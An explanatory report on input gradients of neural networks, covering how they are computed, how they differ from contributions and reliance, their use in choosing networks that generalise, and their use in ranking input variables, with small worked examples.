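# Input Gradients as Measures of a Neural Network's Sensitivity to Its Inputs

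## What an input derivative is and how it is computed

An input gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input to a neural network. Each derivative is the rate at which the network's output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Since about 1990, researchers have used these derivatives to choose networks that will do well on new data and to rank input variables by importance. They have also used them to draw saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph where the derivative is large. People often read such a map as a record of what the model "looks at", but whether that reading is right depends a good deal on basic properties of derivatives.

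### From network to gradient

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a patient's age and blood pressure, and outputs one or more numbers. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay constant while the inputs vary.

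Write the output as f(x₁, …, xₙ). The partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the limit of

[f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / h

as the step h shrinks to zero. The input gradient collects these partial derivatives for all n inputs, at one particular input. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each of them, and stacking the gradients gives the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per input. A classifier that sorts colour pictures of 200 by 200 pixels into 1,000 classes has 120,000 inputs, so its Jacobian has 120 million entries. A saliency map for one class uses a single row.

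A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and two ReLU units:

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 2)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Value entering unit 1 | Value entering unit 2 | Output f | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 5 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (3, −6) | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) |

The weights are the same in every row, and yet there are four different gradients. At (1, 1) the output is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. At (3, 1) the two inputs tie. At (3, −6) raising x₁ lowers the output. And at (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, although x₁ plainly matters to this function: move it from 0 to 1 and the output goes from 0 to 1. (Flat stretches like this are a case of saturation, which causes real trouble for attribution and comes up again with the mathematical results.)

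So this network's sensitivity to x₁ depends on the point at which it is measured. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region of input space and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. The derivative does not exist on the border, so software sets the unit's derivative there by convention, usually to zero.

People treat these derivatives as measures of importance by analogy with linear models. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which popularized gradient saliency maps, starts from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is a reasonable measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such single set of weights, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the coefficients of that function are the input gradient. The approximation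 can be inaccurate farther from the image. In the example, the gradient at (1, 1) correctly predicts that a step of 0.1 in x₁ raises the output by 0.2. It also predicts that a step of 2 raises the output by 4, to 6, but the true value at (3, 1) is 5.

The derivative describes only the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading gradient-based scores as causal effects, because that requires assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which rarely hold. A network that predicts house prices may have a large derivative for the number of bathrooms, but an owner who adds one will not necessarily recover the expense. Some derivatives do not correspond to a possible change. If an input records whether a patient smokes as 0 or 1, the network can compute an output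 for 0.3, although no patient can have that value.

### The chain rule and the backward pass

Software can compute these derivatives using the chain rule of calculus. A network is a chain of simple steps, and the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its steps. Each step is either a weighted sum or an activation function. When one input to a weighted sum changes, the sum changes by that amount times the weight on that input, so the derivative is the weight. The derivative of an activation function is its slope at the value it received. For ReLU, that slope is 1 if the value was positive and 0 if it was negative.

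For a whole layer, the weights form a matrix W and the slopes sit on the diagonal of a matrix D. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write the Jacobian of a network with L layers as the product

J = D_L W_L · … · D₂ W₂ · D₁ W₁

If the last layer has no activation function, as is usual for a classifier's scores, its D drops out. The W's are the same for every input, so the gradient varies with the input only through the D's, whose slopes depend on which units are on.

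At (3, 1), the two units receive 6 and 1 on the forward pass, so both are on and both slopes are 1. The backward pass starts at the output with 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself. Multiplying by the output weights gives 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, and the slopes change neither. The derivative for x₁ is then 1 × 2 from the first unit plus −1 × 1 from the second, which totals 1. The derivative for x₂ is 1 × 1 plus −1 × 0, also 1. At (1, 1) the second unit is off, so its slope is 0 and it contributes nothing, which leaves x₁ with a derivative of 2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same arithmetic as a sum over paths, where each path from an input to the output contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. These contributions can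 cancel. At (3, 1), x₁ has one path worth 2 and another worth −1, and the gradient shows only their sum.

Long products tend to explode or vanish. Pennington and colleagues study very wide networks with newly drawn random weights. In these networks, the squared factor by which J stretches a small change averages χ^L, where L is the number of layers and χ depends on the spread of the weights and the slopes of the activation. Over 50 layers, χ = 0.9 gives about 0.005 and χ = 1.1 gives about 117. Trained networks may not follow this formula, but their Jacobians are still long products, so a larger gradient in one network than in another does not by itself show that the first relies more on its input.

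This method is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that the forward and backward passes together take less than six times the work of evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times. The alternative is to change each input slightly in turn and measure the change in the output. For the 120,000-input picture above, that takes 120,001 runs of the network, and the results are only approximate because a large step misses the curvature and a tiny one loses the difference in rounding error. In Baydin and colleagues' test on a 50-variable function from physics, changing the inputs one at a time took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function, while reverse mode took about twice as long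 as evaluating it. Reverse mode needs more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward pass. The backward pass must also be repeated for each output, so a full Jacobian for 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes.

The backward pass is best known from training, where it is called backpropagation. Baydin and colleagues trace the idea through control theory in the 1960s and Linnainmaa's 1970 description to the 1986 work by Rumelhart and colleagues that made it famous. Current frameworks such as PyTorch still use it, as *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) explains.

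Training, however, uses the weight gradient, which is the derivative of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was, with respect to each weight. The weight gradient holds the training example fixed and varies the weights, while an input gradient does the reverse. Computing an input gradient of the output itself also doesn't require knowing the right answer. In the small network at (3, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is 1. The derivative with respect to the weight of 2 that connects x₁ to the first unit is 3, because that weight multiplies an input whose value is 3. The two kinds of gradient share nearly all their arithmetic, and one backward pass can compute both, so input gradients take little extra work for anyone who already has training software.

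### Units and standardisation

A derivative is measured in units of output per unit of input, so its size depends on the units chosen for the input. Suppose x₁ in the small network is a length in metres. At (1, 1), the derivative is 2 per metre for x₁ and 1 for x₂. If we record the same length in centimetres and divide the weights on x₁ by 100 to keep every prediction the same, the derivative for x₁ becomes 0.02 per centimetre, while the derivative for x₂ is still 1. Ranking the inputs by raw derivative would put x₁ first when the length is in metres, but x₂ first by a factor of fifty when it is in centimetres.

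The usual remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean over the data and dividing by its standard deviation s, a measure of how widely the variable spreads. The derivative with respect to the standardised variable is s times the raw derivative, so it gives the change in output per standard deviation of input. If lengths in the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the standardised derivative for x₁ is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. In centimetres it is 0.02 × 10, which is also 0.2. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised derivative is 0.5, which is larger than that of x₁ in either unit. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) documents a package for the statistics language R that computes input derivatives and averages them over a data set, and it advises users to normalise inputs first for this reason.

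Standardising replaces an arbitrary unit with one that depends on the data set, so the comparison is still not absolute. For example, height has a different standard deviation in a sample of adults than in a sample that includes children. Pixels are easier to compare because they all share one brightness scale, which may partly explain why the issue gets so little attention in work on images.

### Logits and probabilities

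A classifier has one output per class, and those outputs exist in two versions. The last layer produces raw scores, called logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)]

An input gradient can be computed for either a class's logit or its probability, and the two can look quite different. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logits. They were also generating artificial images that maximise the output for a class, and they noted that a class's probability can be raised by lowering the scores of its rivals, which reveals little about the class itself. A second reason to use logits is that the probability's gradient shrinks towards zero where the classifier is most confident. With two classes, the gradient of p₁ equals p₁(1 − p₁) times the difference between the two logit gradients,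 and at 99% confidence that factor is about 0.01.

Logits have a drawback too, because softmax depends only on the differences between them, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input, say 5x₂, to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the derivative of every logit with respect to x₂ by 5. One could produce nearly any saliency map this way without changing the classifier's decisions, so they conclude that the gradient of an individual logit means nothing on its own. No one builds classifiers with such a term on purpose, but the standard training loss does nothing to rule it out, since it depends only on the probabilities. The gradient of the loss therefore doesn't have this problem, and neither does the gradient of the difference between two logits,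 because the added function cancels.

### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

When someone asks how important an input is, they may have any of three questions in mind, and Ancona and colleagues have an example with money in it that pulls them apart. A linear model predicts a customer's capital in ten years from two investments, here a savings account x₁ and a fund x₂:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

A customer deciding where to put the next dollar needs the *sensitivity*, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. This is the derivative. It is 1.05 for the account and 10 for the fund, so the fund is the better place for the next dollar.

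Suppose this customer holds $100,000 in the account and $1,000 in the fund, for a predicted total of $115,000, and asks where the total comes from. The answer depends on each input's *contribution*, the part of the output's value credited to that input. Measured against having invested nothing, the account contributes $105,000 and the fund $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the fund, but its total requires $10,000.) The account therefore ranks above the fund by contribution, the reverse of their order by derivative. Sarpong and Commey insist that a contribution also needs a stated reference. If the reference is instead a neighbour with the same savings and no fund, the account contributes nothing and the fund contributes the whole $10,000 difference, although the derivatives are the same in both comparisons.

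In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) relate sensitivity to what would make an image "more/less a car", and contribution to what makes it a car. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) distinguishes the two by whether they should add up to the output. Contributions should, but derivatives are not expected to. The simplest way to get from derivatives to contributions is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input. In the investment model, this gives exactly the contributions relative to a reference of zero. Montavon and colleagues show that the products also add up to the output in ReLU networks without biases. With biases they may not. In the small network at (1, 1), for example, the products are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, but the output is 2.

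The word "saliency" has different meanings in the literature. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on language models, uses it for roughly what is called contribution here, while the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the size of the derivative, which is sensitivity.

The bank that runs the model instead wants to know how much worse its forecasts would get if one of the inputs were garbage. This is the model's *reliance* on that input, meaning how much its output or accuracy changes when someone alters or removes the input in a stated way. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define one version in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They keep the model fixed, replace each person's value for one input with that of another person drawn at random, and divide the average loss afterwards by the average loss before. A result of 1 means no reliance on that input,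 and 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss.

Suppose the bank's forecasts miss by $5,000 each time, as often too high as too low. Half its customers have $100,000 in the account and half have nothing in it, but all have exactly $1,000 in the fund. Scrambling the fund column changes nothing, so reliance on the fund is 1, the lowest value for an input of no use, even though the sensitivity to the fund is ten dollars per dollar. Scrambling the account column gives half the customers a wrong balance, and their forecasts then miss by $105,000 on average. This raises the overall average error to $55,000, so reliance on the account is 11.

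One could also measure reliance by setting the input to zero, or by deleting it and training a new model, and these methods give different numbers. Fisher and colleagues object that the second method compares two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the input. These measures all involve changes of realistic size, often across many cases, whereas a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a single case.

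In a linear model, the derivative is the same everywhere, so anyone who also has the input values, a reference and the data can use it to calculate contributions and reliance. In a deep network, the derivative describes only very small changes around one point, but a user who draws a saliency map usually wants to know about contribution or reliance. The rest of this report is about how much that user can infer about either from a sensitivity.

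## Numerical experiments on sensitivity and generalisation

Researchers used input gradients to compare whole networks before they used them to explain predictions. Training the same network twice from different random weights gives two different functions, and both may fit the training data equally well. The better function is the one that generalises, meaning that it also predicts well on data outside the training set. A network that overfits reproduces the noise in its training data along with the pattern, and in the early 1990s several researchers argued that overfitting can be detected in the network's input gradients.

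Suppose the true relation is 0.8 sin(2πx), whose slope never exceeds about 5. Two training points lie 0.02 apart, and noise has raised one by 0.1 and lowered the other by 0.1. A network that passes through both points needs an extra slope of about 10 between them to fit the noise. Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, conclude that, among networks that fit equally well, one should choose the least sensitive. Other researchers had already tried to build this preference into training.

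### Penalties on derivatives

Training with a penalty minimises E + λΩ, where E is the ordinary training error, Ω is large for functions the designer wants to avoid, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At a Paris conference in 1990, Matsuoka proposed the norm of the Jacobian as the penalty, and Bishop proposed a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. Under Bishop's penalty, a straight line incurs no penalty however steep it is. His *Curvature-Driven Smoothing* (1993) shows how to train with it. The extra computation grows with the number of inputs, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

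Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced a penalty that they called double backpropagation because training with it requires a second backward pass to compute the derivative of a derivative. Their fuller account, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), reports significant improvement on several test sets and architectures, including some that already did very well. The penalty also produced smaller weights, which kept the units in the nearly linear part of their activation functions.

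Double backpropagation penalises the derivative of the error, rather than of the output, with respect to the input. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) writes out the difference. With squared error and a single output f, the penalised derivative is 2(f − y) times the input gradient, where y is the target. If the output is off by 0.1 at a point where the slope is 10, the derivative is 2 and the penalty is its square, 4. If the output equals the target, the penalty at that point is zero whatever the slope. The penalty is therefore largest where the network is both steep and wrong, and it is zero for a network that has already fitted every noisy point exactly.

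Weight decay, an older method, keeps a network's weights small, but Flake and Pearlmutter point out in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* that large weights in a nonlinear network do not always mean large derivatives, or small weights small ones. They give an algorithm that trains a network on its derivatives using a constant multiple of the usual computation. They demonstrate it on a network with ten hidden units, trained only on the slopes of an unknown curve. The network learned the slopes very accurately but approximated the curve itself poorly. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee that a network's derivatives match those of the system it models. Flake and Pearlmutter cite earlier studies in which networks trained on noisy data from chaotic systems predicted the outputs accurately but gave wrong values for quantities that depend on the Jacobian.

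Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*, considered networks that are trained on clean data but receive noisy inputs in use. The practical example was locating a point source of radiation from an array of receivers behind a lens. Webb showed that generalisation improves in this setting if the training error includes a penalty proportional to the variance of the expected noise.

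A cheaper trick was already in circulation, which was to add the noise during training. Each time an example comes up, the software shifts its inputs by a small random amount and leaves the target alone, so the network has trouble fitting any single point exactly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this amounts to a derivative penalty. (Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties on squared derivatives.) Take one input and one output, let the noise have mean zero and variance η², and expand f to second order around x. The average squared error against a target t is then approximately

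[f(x) − t]² + η² { f′(x)² + [f(x) − t] f″(x) }

The paper has an extra factor of ½ in the last term, which doesn't affect the argument. Webb had already derived the two-part form. The last term is awkward for training because it has no lower bound, but Bishop showed that it vanishes at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output at each x is the average of the targets there, apart from a correction of order η². So f(x) − t averages to nearly zero, leaving only η² f′(x)². For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a slope of 5 adds 0.0025 to the error at that point, and a slope of 10 adds 0.01.

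The equivalence holds only for small noise. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, the penalty divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. The penalty for a given slope in the probability is therefore largest where the network is most confident.

### Fifty networks and three indices

Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek objected to penalties because a penalised error still has many local minima, and the method provides no basis for preferring one. They proposed training many networks on the plain error, stopping them all by the same rule, and only then using the derivatives to choose among them.

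They compared three indices for the choice. Let d_j be the input gradient at training example j, with one component d_je for each input e, and let dd_je be the corresponding second derivative. The first index adds up the squared length of the gradient over all N training examples:

SSD = Σ_j ‖d_j‖²

For a network with one output this is Bishop's 1995 penalty multiplied by 2N, so the index and the penalty measure the same thing.

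CURV adds up a measure of curvature, which for a single input is

k_j = dd_j² / (1 + d_j²)³

This is the square of the standard curvature of a plane curve. Dimopoulos and colleagues point out that it can be tiny where a function is very steep, giving the exponential eˣ as an example. The formula gives 0.125 at x = 0, but about 0.000006 at x = 3, where the slope is about 20.

The third index, GSI, was their own proposal. It starts from a product of first and second derivatives at each example:

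D_j = Σ_e (dd_je · d_je)²

Each term D_j is large only if the function is both steep and bending at that point. GSI combines the D_j over all the examples and also depends on k, the number of times the second derivative changes sign, divided by N. The curve starts bending the other way at each sign change, so k reflects how much the function wiggles. A steep straight line has D = 0 everywhere, so GSI is not strictly a measure of sensitivity, although the paper presents it as one.

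The experiments used two single-variable functions, the sine 0.8 sin(2πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 and the Gaussian exp(−x²) from −2 to 2, each with and without added noise, giving four tasks. The training set had 25 points for the sine and 20 for the Gaussian. For each task, Dimopoulos and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same single-hidden-layer architecture and training data, changing only the random initial weights. Training stopped when the squared error, as a fraction of the data's variance, fell below a threshold. They then computed the same error on separate validation data and correlated it with each index.

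| Task | SSD | CURV | GSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.089 | 0.406 | 0.664 |
| Sine with noise | 0.874 | −0.254 | 0.907 |
| Gaussian | 0.394 | −0.337 | 0.958 |
| Gaussian with noise | 0.694 | −0.001 | 0.921 |

A useful index has a correlation near 1 with validation error. GSI has the highest correlation in every row. CURV is of no use, and its correlation is negative for the clean Gaussian. SSD, the only one of the three built from first derivatives alone, does fairly well when the data are noisy and poorly when they are clean. This is roughly what one would expect from the original idea, since steepness is less informative when there is no noise to fit.

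A second test split the 50 networks at the median validation error and compared the average of each index between the two halves. GSI differed significantly in all four tasks, SSD in two and CURV in none.

Dimopoulos and colleagues say they ran too few experiments to claim that a lower GSI means better generalisation. They suggest a looser rule: pick a network from the quarter with the lowest GSI, because it is more likely to generalise well. They also warn against using any of the indices to decide when to stop training. The indices do not measure the error, and a network whose weights start near zero has a very low GSI before it has learned anything, so a low value is informative only when comparing networks that already fit the data.

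The results also call for caution because both functions are artificial and only the starting weights vary. The networks also differed little in quality. In the noisy Gaussian task, the plotted validation errors range from roughly 0.095 to 0.125 of the variance, so even a perfect index would have offered little improvement. Every task had only one input, which matters a great deal for how later researchers interpreted the paper.

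### From one total to a term for each input

The 1995 paper ranks networks with a single input, so it could not rank input variables. People still often cite it as the origin of PaD (partial derivatives), a method for ranking input variables.

The step from one to the other is short, though. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of its squared components, so SSD is a double sum, over examples and over inputs, and the order of summation does not matter:

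SSD = Σ_j Σ_e d_je² = Σ_e SSD_e, where SSD_e = Σ_j d_je²

For example, the gradients of the two-input ReLU network from the previous section were (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) at the four inputs in the table. Their squared lengths are 5, 2, 0 and 1, so SSD is 8. Adding the squared components by column gives 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6 for x₁ and 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for x₂. Dividing by the four examples gives mean squared sensitivities of 1.5 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first.

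The algebra is sound, but the 1995 experiments are not evidence for the input ranking. They tested whether the total predicts error across networks, and could not have tested whether the separate terms rank inputs correctly. The ranking also comes from splitting SSD, which did worse than GSI in all four tasks.

### Tests on thousands of networks

Derivative penalties came back into use with deep learning. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) applied one to auto-encoders, which compress an input into an internal code and then reconstruct it. Auto-encoders trained with a penalty on the Jacobian of the code matched or outperformed other regularised auto-encoders, including ones trained to remove noise from their inputs.

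Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested the link between sensitivity and generalisation in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, from 2 to 65 layers deep and from 1 to 65,536 units wide, with five activation functions, five training algorithms, and either true or random labels. The data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. A smaller experiment also used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. To make the networks comparable, they nearly always kept only those that classified the training set perfectly, or almost perfectly for CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10.

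Their measure is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over test images. They computed it from the class probabilities, after the softmax, and it needs no labels. If random noise of small variance ε is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the outputs is ε times the squared norm, so the norm captures the average effect of small random changes.

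On all four data sets, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy). The number of parameters was a poor predictor of this gap by comparison. The network that generalised best on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the data.

Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Using correct rather than random labels, randomly shifting and flipping the training images, replacing a saturating activation with ReLU, and training on small batches each lowered both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap. The comparison between correct and random labels is the closest to the argument of the early 1990s. A network that fits random labels perfectly has fitted only noise, and its Jacobian norm was indeed higher.

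Sensitivity depended on where it was measured. In a network trained on handwritten digits, it dropped sharply near the training images and rose between images of different digits. It stayed uniform along random paths far from any real image. An average over arbitrary inputs would therefore mostly describe regions where no one will use the network.

The norm is less reliable for a single prediction. Test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. This happens because the softmax shrinks the gradient of a probability wherever the classifier is confident, even if its prediction is wrong.

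*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) extended the tests to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, and used a measure that needs no derivatives. The measure is the variance of the change in the logits when random noise is added to an input. In the paper's experiments, computing it took less than a tenth of the time needed for the Jacobian. Across many sizes of several well-known architectures trained on part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithm of this sensitivity and the logarithm of the test loss was 0.97.

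That correlation is inflated by networks that no one would use. The logarithm of the loss in the plot runs up to about 20, but it is only about 0.8 for a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. When Forouzesh and colleagues tested four practical architectures with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation fell to 0.65. The Jacobian norm after the softmax, the measure used by Novak and colleagues, had a correlation of only 0.12.

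Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the logits, before the softmax, less predictive than that of the probabilities after it, while Forouzesh and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the explanation may be that Novak and colleagues were predicting accuracy and Forouzesh and colleagues were predicting loss. Halving all the logits doesn't change any decision, so accuracy stays the same, but it changes the loss and divides the sensitivity of the logits by four. A measure taken before the softmax therefore has an advantage in predicting loss that it lacks in predicting accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues add that a confident mistake raises the loss a great deal but leaves the gradient after the softmax tiny.

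They also offer a theory of why sensitivity should track loss. Test error includes bias, which is how far the average prediction of many retrained networks is from the truth, and variance, which is how much those networks' predictions differ from each other. Under strong simplifying assumptions, variance is proportional to sensitivity, so sensitivity approximates the whole test error when training error is near zero and bias is small. The approximation gets worse when there are few training examples, and it fails when labels are noisy, because sensitivity does not depend on the labels. The measured correlation was weaker outside image classification, at 0.77 on a standard data set of Boston house prices.

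### What a correlation across networks can show

Forouzesh and colleagues also measured sensitivity before training, in networks with weights from a standard normal distribution, and it predicted the test loss after training with a correlation of 0.98. The explanation from the early 1990s does not easily account for this result, because an untrained network has not fitted any noise. Its sensitivity comes from its architecture, and with this choice of weights it grows as (H/2)^M for M layers of H units, which is about 4 billion for four layers of 500. This growth is the explosion of long products described in the previous section. At least some of the correlation across architectures must therefore reflect how well-conditioned the networks were at the start. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work linking a stable Jacobian before training to better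 training and generalisation.

*TPV* (2025) perturbs the weights of a trained network instead of its inputs, and finds that the resulting variance in the predictions also correlates well with test loss. A high Jacobian norm may therefore be one of several symptoms of a badly trained network. Even if it is only a symptom, it can still be useful for choosing between networks, and it can be computed without labelled data.

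*Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) extends the idea to spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses. It flips input components at random and counts how often the output changes. Training significantly lowered that count whenever test accuracy was high enough. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a black-box measure for networks that predict numbers. For a given size of input noise, it suggests an upper bound on the squared error that holds with high probability.

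Experiments with penalties provide better evidence about cause than correlations do, because they change the sensitivity deliberately. The gains that Drucker and Le Cun reported support a causal link but do not prove it, since double backpropagation also shrank the weights, which may itself improve generalisation. More recently, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) tests a new norm of the Jacobian as a penalty for image classifiers and compares it with three established ones.

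These results do not show which inputs a network uses. Suppose two networks have two inputs each, and the gradient is (5, 0) everywhere for one and (0, 5) everywhere for the other. Their Jacobian norms are equal, so any rule based on the norm treats them alike, although the first responds only to its first input and the second only to its second. Measuring sensitivity to a particular feature requires the derivative in that feature's direction.

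*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a modern form of double backpropagation to penalise a model's response along one chosen direction in its internal representation, which stands for a shortcut that the model should not use. The paper compares a penalty on the gradient with penalties on the effect of shuffling or deleting the shortcut, which measure the model's reliance on it. When the score is a linear function of the representation, all these penalties equal the same quantity up to a constant and lead to the same corrected model. With ReLU units, the match is no longer guaranteed. The gradient depends on the representation only through which units are on, so the gradient penalty can change the weights but gives no training signal to adjust the biases, which help determine where each unit switches on.

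## Ranking input variables over a whole data set

To rank input variables, one summarises the derivatives for each input separately over many examples. Engineers and software vendors were doing this by the early 1990s, often to see which measurements they could leave out.

Ruck (1990), in *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*, proposed a saliency measure that adds up the absolute derivatives of every output with respect to one input. Evaluating these derivatives on a full grid would take too many points, since 10 values for each of 10 inputs gives ten billion combinations. Ruck instead started from each training example and moved one input at a time across its range, which takes 10,000 points for 100 examples. The resulting ranking was similar to that of a conventional statistical method for choosing features. Ruck also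 found that the networks effectively ignored useless inputs, and that two different training algorithms led to the same weighting of the inputs.

Klimasauskas explained the idea to programmers in a 1991 magazine article, *Neural Nets Tell Why*, which included C code. The code estimates each derivative by moving one input slightly up and then slightly down. In the article's example, a network scores a credit application at 0.3, below the required 0.5. Raising income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting lifts it only to 0.31. Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal.

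Klimasauskas warns that the ranking of inputs could be different for another applicant. The article's demonstration network switches between 0 and 1 at a few borders and is sensitive mainly near them. Klimasauskas suggests enlarging the input step until the output changes. The other remedy is to combine the derivatives from many cases in one of several ways.

### Mean, standard deviation, mean square and maximum

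As in the previous section, let d_je be the derivative for input e at example j, with N examples in all. The usual summaries for input e are

mean: m_e = (1/N) Σ_j d_je

standard deviation: s_e = √[(1/N) Σ_j (d_je − m_e)²]

mean squared sensitivity: (1/N) Σ_j d_je²

maximum: max_j |d_je|

Take f = x₁² + x₂ and five examples in which x₁ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is always 1.

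| Summary of the derivatives | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0 |
| Mean squared sensitivity | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 |

The mean derivative with respect to x₁ is zero, which makes x₁ look as if it has no effect. The derivative is negative on the left and positive on the right, and the two sides cancel on any data that are symmetric around zero. Squares cannot cancel, so the mean square ranks x₁ first. The mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, which is 0 + 2 = 2 for x₁ and 1 + 0 = 1 for x₂.

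Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, explain how to read the mean and standard deviation of an input's derivative together. If both are near zero, the input has no relationship with the output. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear, and if the standard deviation is large, it is non-linear. "Non-linear" here has to include interactions between inputs. In f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies over the data even though f is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed.

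### Deleting inputs

*Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Zurada, 1994) includes an appended paper by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete on summarizing each input's gradients over a data set to decide which inputs to delete. The paper considers the root mean square, the mean absolute value and the maximum. Using the maximum helps keep an input that matters for only a few examples, but a few noisy examples can also make a useless input look important. Averaging tends to reduce the effect of those noisy examples.

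For a network with several outputs, they score each input by the largest sensitivity of any output to it. They then sort the scores and find the largest gap between neighbouring scores. If that gap is sufficiently larger than all the others, they delete every input below it and retrain the network.

Their first test had four random inputs and two outputs. The first output depended on x₁ and x₂, and the second on x₂ and x₃. After they trained the network on 81 examples, the first output had low sensitivity to x₃ and x₄, and the second to x₁ and x₄. Only x₄ had low sensitivities for both outputs, so they deleted it, and the smaller network reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they deleted an input that the method had not recommended deleting, the error stayed near 0.25, compared with a target of 0.001.

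The second test had 20 inputs, four outputs and 500 noisy examples. Seven of the inputs affected the outputs, but two of these had only a very small influence by design. All three measures gave the same ranking, which placed those two inputs below some that had no influence. Zurada and colleagues accept this because the network's remaining error was too large for such weak effects to matter. Still, the order at the bottom of a ranking can be wrong even when the top is right. The maximum also gave no clear cutoff between important and unimportant inputs.

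### Trout and the PaD method

Ecologists had neural networks that predicted a species' abundance well, but they also wanted to know which features of its habitat mattered. Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) trained a network to predict trout abundance from eight environmental variables, then fed it made-up combinations of values. Elevation was the main factor, but shelter, the speed of the water near the bottom and the Froude number (a measure of the water's speed relative to its depth) were also important. The network's responses resembled field observations, which Lek and colleagues took as a sign that the model could be trusted.

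Dimopoulos, Lek and colleagues' PaD method uses derivatives instead of made-up inputs. It plots each derivative against the value of its input, with one dot per example, to show where raising the input raises the output and where it lowers the output. It then ranks the inputs by SSD_e from the previous section, which gives the same order as the mean squared sensitivity.

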